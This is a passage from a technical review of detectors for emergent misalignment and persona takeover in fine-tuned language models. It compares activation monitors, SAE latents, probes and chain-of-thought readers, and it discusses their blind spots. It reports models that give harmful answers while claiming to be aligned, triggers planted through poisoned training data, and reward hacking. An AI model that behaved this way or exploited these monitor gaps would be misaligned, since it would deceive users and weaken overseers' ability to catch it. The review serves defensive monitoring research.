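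In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to flag dangerous checkpoints during fine-tuning. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its gradable answers were misaligned. Their own monitor uses seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. They found these directions by contrasting the model's activations under opposite system prompts. They then averaged the activation at the last prompt token over 115 neutral prompts and measured how far this average had moved along each direction since training began. A separate regression for each of four open models converted that movement into a predicted rate of misalignment. The test covered 468 checkpoints from datasets not used to fit the regressions.

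| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| SAE with 256 latents | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The SAE's poor result is weak evidence about persona latents. The SAE was trained in a few seconds and had fewer latents than the activations had dimensions (3,584 or 4,096), whereas the GPT-4o dictionary had 2.1 million. It also encoded an average of many activations, which ordinary SAEs reconstruct poorly, and each regression used 256 features with only 156 labelled checkpoints.

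Even the best monitor gave little advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it fired before the run reached the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. It never fired when training began from an already misaligned model, presumably because it detects change and the harmful change had already happened. Measuring the rise in latent #10 has the same weakness, so an auditor needs activations from a version of the model known to be good for comparison.

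### Flagging a bad response

Even a badly misaligned model gives many acceptable answers, so flagging the model doesn't identify which responses to block. In *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) built a detector for individual responses. They mainly argue that metaphors in training data help misalignment spread between subjects, but they also used model diffing to find SAE features associated with misalignment in Qwen3-32B. They then trained a logistic regression on those features to predict, before the model began writing its answer, whether the answer would be misaligned.

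The training set had 100 questions, half of which led to misaligned answers. The test set had another 100 from the same dataset, with the same balance.

| Features used | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 75% |
| 25 | 89% | 76% |
| 50 | 94% | 80% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the features carry some information. But with 100 test questions, the 95% confidence interval around 80% runs from about 72% to 88%, and the growing gap between training and test accuracy suggests overfitting. The figures are accuracies at one threshold, not AUROCs, so they don't show the detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate.

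Reading the features before the answer also limits the detector, because all samples from one prompt still share the same state at that point. If a question produces a bad answer 40% of the time, a detector that reads only that state can't distinguish the bad samples from the rest. The detector may partly have learned which questions are likely to produce bad answers.

It also isn't clearly a persona detector. The features that Hu and colleagues list as most important are mostly topics and formats: evading controls, everyday safety advice, high-stakes situations, extreme health regimens, and structural markers such as "Note". No comparable accuracy figures seem to exist for latent #10 on individual responses. Its peak activation did separate persona jailbreaks from harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, but that test was on prompts, and adopting a character that a jailbreak requests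 doesn't count as a takeover.

### Flagging the token where it begins

The closest token-level work is on reward hacking. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm et al., 2026) tracks signals of reward hacking through a model's chain of thought. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the method passes the residual stream through an SAE as the model writes, then applies linear probes to the resulting features to estimate the probability of reward hacking at every token.

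Wilhelm and colleagues found that the timing of the signal differed between models, and that longer reasoning could amplify it in models trained with faulty rewards. This shows that a token-by-token monitor based on SAE features is feasible. But cheating on a task differs from becoming another character, and a rising signal doesn't show how soon an alarm would have caught the change.

Nobody seems to have published a detection delay for a persona feature, meaning the number of tokens between the start of a takeover and the alarm. To measure it, annotators have to mark the start using only the text. A fair summary has to include the takeovers the alarm missed, since a detector that catches only the most obvious 20% could have a short median delay on those. It also has to give the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, because lowering the threshold shortens the delay.

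### Rare takeovers and false alarms

Suppose an alarm detects 90% of takeovers and sounds on 1% of ordinary responses. If one response in 1,000 contains a takeover, 100,000 responses contain 100 takeovers. The alarm detects 90 of them and also sounds on 999 of the 99,900 ordinary responses. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are true.

For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. If a detector with the 80% accuracy that Hu and colleagues reported made errors equally often on good and bad responses, only 0.4% of its alarms would be true at this base rate.

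The same alarm is much more useful on a model that is known to be misaligned. In Vetter and colleagues' worst model, about 35% of answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. If 35% of responses contained takeovers, about 98% of the alarms would be correct. A developer could therefore test the model first and treat alarms on individual responses as urgent only if the model looks misaligned. This plan could fail with an otherwise healthy model that slips into another character once in a thousand conversations, because a test of average behaviour is unlikely to reveal this.

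Checking every token multiplies the opportunities for error. If each token has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a 500-token response is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%.$$

A 2,000-token chain of thought would trigger a false alarm 86% of the time. To limit false alarms to 1% of 500-token responses, the false-alarm rate per token would have to be about 0.002%.

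False alarms tend to cluster, because an activation that is high at one token is often high at the next. If they come in runs of ten tokens, a rate of 0.1% per token means one run every 10,000 tokens, so only about 5% of 500-token responses contain one. In the extreme case, the feature is high throughout a few responses and low in all the others, and just 0.1% of responses set off the alarm. If errors were independent, the same rate per token would produce a false alarm in 39% of responses. A developer therefore has to count false alarms on whole responses.

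### What smoothing costs

The usual way to reduce false alarms from brief spikes is to average the activation over recent tokens. The values in the next table are for a running average that keeps a share λ of its old value at each token, assuming independent noise across tokens. The delay is the number of tokens the average takes to rise halfway to its new level after the feature jumps.

| λ | Noise remaining | Delay |
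|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 100% | 1 token |
| 0.8 | 33% | 4 tokens |
| 0.95 | 16% | 14 tokens |
| 0.99 | 7% | 69 tokens |

With λ = 0.99, a 50-token villainous passage could end before the alarm sounded. Correlated noise worsens the trade-off between noise and delay. If the correlation between readings is 0.9 for neighbours and decays steadily with distance, a plain average of 20 tokens contains as much information as about 1.8 independent readings. It removes only about a quarter of the noise, compared with 78% for independent readings, with the same delay.

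The rarity of takeovers also delays detection. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the odds against a takeover start at 999 to 1, and making them even takes $\ln 999 = 6.9$ nats of evidence. If each villainous token supplies 0.1 nats on average, that takes 69 tokens. For an alarm to be right nine times out of ten, it needs 9.1 nats, or 91 tokens. A feature that supplied 0.5 nats per token would reduce these delays to 14 and 19 tokens. These estimates are optimistic because they treat the start of the takeover as known, but they suggest that finding a more informative feature can help more than tuning the smoothing.

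Whether the delay matters depends on what the alarm is for. If it selects conversations for later review, it can go off at the end of the response. If it has to stop harmful text before a user reads it, either the delay must be short or the service must buffer the latest 50 or 100 tokens until the monitor has checked them.

### Ordinary text that sets off the alarm

The web pages that most activate latent #10 include a conversation overheard between captured German servicemen of the Second World War, who joke about their attacks, and a news report about awards for the year's most sexist remarks. An Assistant might quote either one accurately when answering a history question. If the alarm records only the model's own tokens, offensive passages in the user's message won't set it off, but a response that repeats such a passage will still activate the latent.

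Fiction that users request can trigger far more alarms than real takeovers do, even when the alarm is otherwise accurate. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 responses contain a villain the user asked for, and the alarm sounds on 12 of them. If one response per 1,000 is a real takeover and the alarm detects 90% of takeovers, at most 7% of alarms are correct, even with no other false alarms. A second classifier could check whether the prompt requested a character and suppress the alarm if it did. The system would then miss some takeovers, since a takeover can also begin inside a story, for example when the narrator starts to threaten the user.

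A feature may also respond to particular words rather than to a speaker. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, developed a test for this. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose peak activation differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary text. This produced a statistically significant increase in activation for 45% to 90% of the features, though some of these effects were as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the main configurations, 23% to 66% of features had an effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

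A language model looked for counterexamples to 248 features that had passed the token test. It wrote non-reasoning passages that should activate each feature, and it paraphrased reasoning passages to remove the activation while keeping the meaning. None of the features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. This standard is strict, because a persistent search will find a few exceptions to almost any feature. An alarm can still be useful if the exceptions are rare in real use.

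Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might represent words rather than the behaviour that accompanies them. Suppose an SAE's sparsity penalty reduces every activation by 0.5 and sets anything smaller to zero. A recurring word contributes 3 units along one direction, which leaves an activation of 2.5. The behaviour also has a total strength of 3, but it takes many forms and spreads over 100 perpendicular directions, with 0.3 in each, so all 100 activations become zero. The SAE then represents only the word, although both were equally strong in the residual stream.

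These experiments concerned reasoning, and the researchers selected features by activation alone. Persona latents such as #10 have also passed a steering test, so probably fewer of them are mere word detectors. But steering doesn't show what activates a latent, so the injection test is still worth running. A researcher could insert "killing" and "executions", two of the words that #10's decoder direction promotes, into ordinary Assistant answers about gardening. They could also rewrite a villain's speech in polite, neutral vocabulary while keeping its intent. A persona feature's activation should stay low on the gardening answers and high on the rewritten speech.

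### Takeovers and other harm that it misses

An alarm that watches a single latent can miss a character because the concept is split between several latents or because TopK has discarded the one being watched. These problems also make the latent's trajectory flicker. Other characters may not activate that latent at all. For example, models trained on subtly wrong advice tend to activate the understatement latent instead. Watching ten latents covers more characters but also raises the false-alarm rate, by up to ten times if their false alarms never coincide.

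Misalignment that needs a trigger is hard to find before a model's release because the tester has to guess the trigger. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. An alarm that runs on live conversations doesn't need a tester to guess the trigger, since the user's message supplies it and the feature can respond then. No one has tested whether persona latents become more active in these triggered responses.

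Attempts to repair a model can leave the same kind of misalignment behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained insecure-code models on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models could then pass the standard tests, but prompts with code-related cues still produced misaligned answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training an insecure-code model on correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%, while latent #10 fell but stayed above its original level. If a model passes every test but the latent is still raised, that could be a reason to search for triggers. The link between the raised latent and hidden triggers is only plausible, because the two results come from different models.

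A persona-feature alarm can also miss harm in the Assistant's own voice. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. The harmfulness figures below count a question if at least one of ten answers to it was harmful.

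| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The models in the last three rows behaved harmfully while describing themselves as aligned. When the insecure-code model had to choose between its own answer and an alternative, it identified its harmless answers as its own 97% of the time but its harmful ones only 14% of the time. In a preliminary analysis of activations, Weckauff and colleagues found that the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the direction for self-assessment. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't always produce a consistent persona that both behaves harmfully and describes itself as harmful.

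A feature that tracks how a model describes itself could stay low throughout this harm. Latent #10 may do better, because it rose in GPT-4o models trained on insecure code. But if a model gives dangerous legal advice in the Assistant's usual tone while expressing its usual values, there may be no other character for a persona feature to detect, so a developer needs a separate detector for harmful content.

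### Would a linear probe do better?

A linear probe learns a direction $w$ directly from labelled activations and outputs the probability

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x(t) + b)}}.$$

An SAE latent's direction comes from unlabelled text, and the researcher finds out afterwards what it represents. The probe has an advantage if the labelled examples resemble the cases it will be used on, because training chooses $w$ to separate the labelled classes. It can also use information that the SAE's reconstruction loses.

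Published comparisons are mixed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that linear probes outperformed SAE-based ones at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were absent from training. In a study of activation monitoring that year, OpenAI found that SAE-based probes outperformed probes on raw activations. The trait monitor's large lead over an SAE suggests that linear directions work better, but the comparison is weak because the SAE's dictionary was tiny. None of these studies tested persona takeover within a response.

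Takeovers also have fewer genuine examples than these tasks. A probe trained on requested villains might learn to detect the request. Even the successful trait monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints when Nghiem and colleagues removed all the harmful-advice and extreme-sports data from its training. An SAE latent needs fewer labels, and its top examples can show that it responds to something like wartime quotations. It makes sense to use the SAE to find out what the signal consists of, then train a probe on the same data and keep whichever performs better on new conversations.

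Both methods take little compute. If the SAE has fixed thresholds, computing one latent takes one dot product per token, the same as a probe. If it uses TopK, the monitor has to compute the pre-activations of all latents to check whether the one being monitored is among the $k$ largest.

### Reading the answer or the chain of thought

The obvious alternative is to have another language model read what the model writes. This second model can distinguish a quotation from a threat, explain its judgment, and work without access to activations, but running it takes more compute. Nghiem and colleagues cite work by McKenzie and colleagues in which linear probes matched medium-sized language-model classifiers at detecting high-stakes conversations, so an internal signal that takes little compute can sometimes work as well.

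A reasoning model may name the character outright in its chain of thought, which is much easier to interpret than an activation of 3.2. For example, the o3-mini versions rewarded for wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy persona." Wang and colleagues counted such mentions by having o3-mini read the complete chains of thought. The ordinary model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT instead.

The misaligned models named personas such as DAN only some of the time, so not naming one proves little. A model may also mention DAN simply because the user did. Wang and colleagues compared how often models named a persona over many prompts, so their finding doesn't show how well a named persona predicts a bad answer in a particular response. According to the survey, an internal monitor doesn't depend on what the model writes.

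Combining the two signals works well only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two alarms each detect 90% of takeovers with a 1% false-alarm rate, and a response is flagged only when both sound. If their errors are independent, the pair detects 81% of takeovers, and at one takeover per 1,000 responses, about 89% of its alarms are true. If half of each alarm's false alarms instead come from the same responses, in which users asked for a villain, only about 14% of the pair's alarms are true, which is little better than using one alarm.

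Researchers also usually score an alarm against labels from models that read the text, and those labels contain errors. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the same answers. They agreed on which of the 36 final models were dangerous, but their Cohen's kappa on individual answers was only 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of ordinary responses as takeovers and only 0.1% of responses are real takeovers, most of the positive labels in the test set will be wrong, so a person has to check them before they can be used to measure the alarm.

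### A checklist for a claimed detector

1. **What does it flag?** An AUROC of 0.99 for models says almost nothing about responses or tokens. The test should count the same unit that the alarm will act on.
2. **Who labelled the takeovers?** Annotators should have worked from the text without seeing activations, and should have excluded characters the user requested.
3. **Was the test data new?** The researchers should have fixed the latents, the threshold and the smoothing before they saw it. New questions from the same dataset are a weaker test than a new subject or a new model.
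4. **How hard were the ordinary responses?** They should include villains in fiction, accurate quotations, dark humour and violent history, in realistic proportions.
5. **How many alarms would be true?** The answer needs a realistic base rate and a false-alarm rate per response. With no false alarms in 300 ordinary responses, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.
6. **How late does it sound?** A token-level claim needs the whole distribution of delays, including takeovers that the alarm missed. The smoothing must use only past tokens.
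7. **Does it follow the speaker or the vocabulary?** Inserting trigger words into harmless answers should leave it quiet, and paraphrasing a villain should not silence it.
8. **What does it add?** A linear probe trained on the same examples and a reader of the partial text are the natural comparisons. Random latents with similar density show how much any active feature would achieve.
9. **Which failures did the test include?** It should cover prompts that resemble the suspect training data, characters other than the comic-book villain, and harmful advice in the Assistant's normal voice.
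10. **Does it still work on the current model?** Further training can move a character's signal to other latents, so each new checkpoint needs at least a short repeat of the test.
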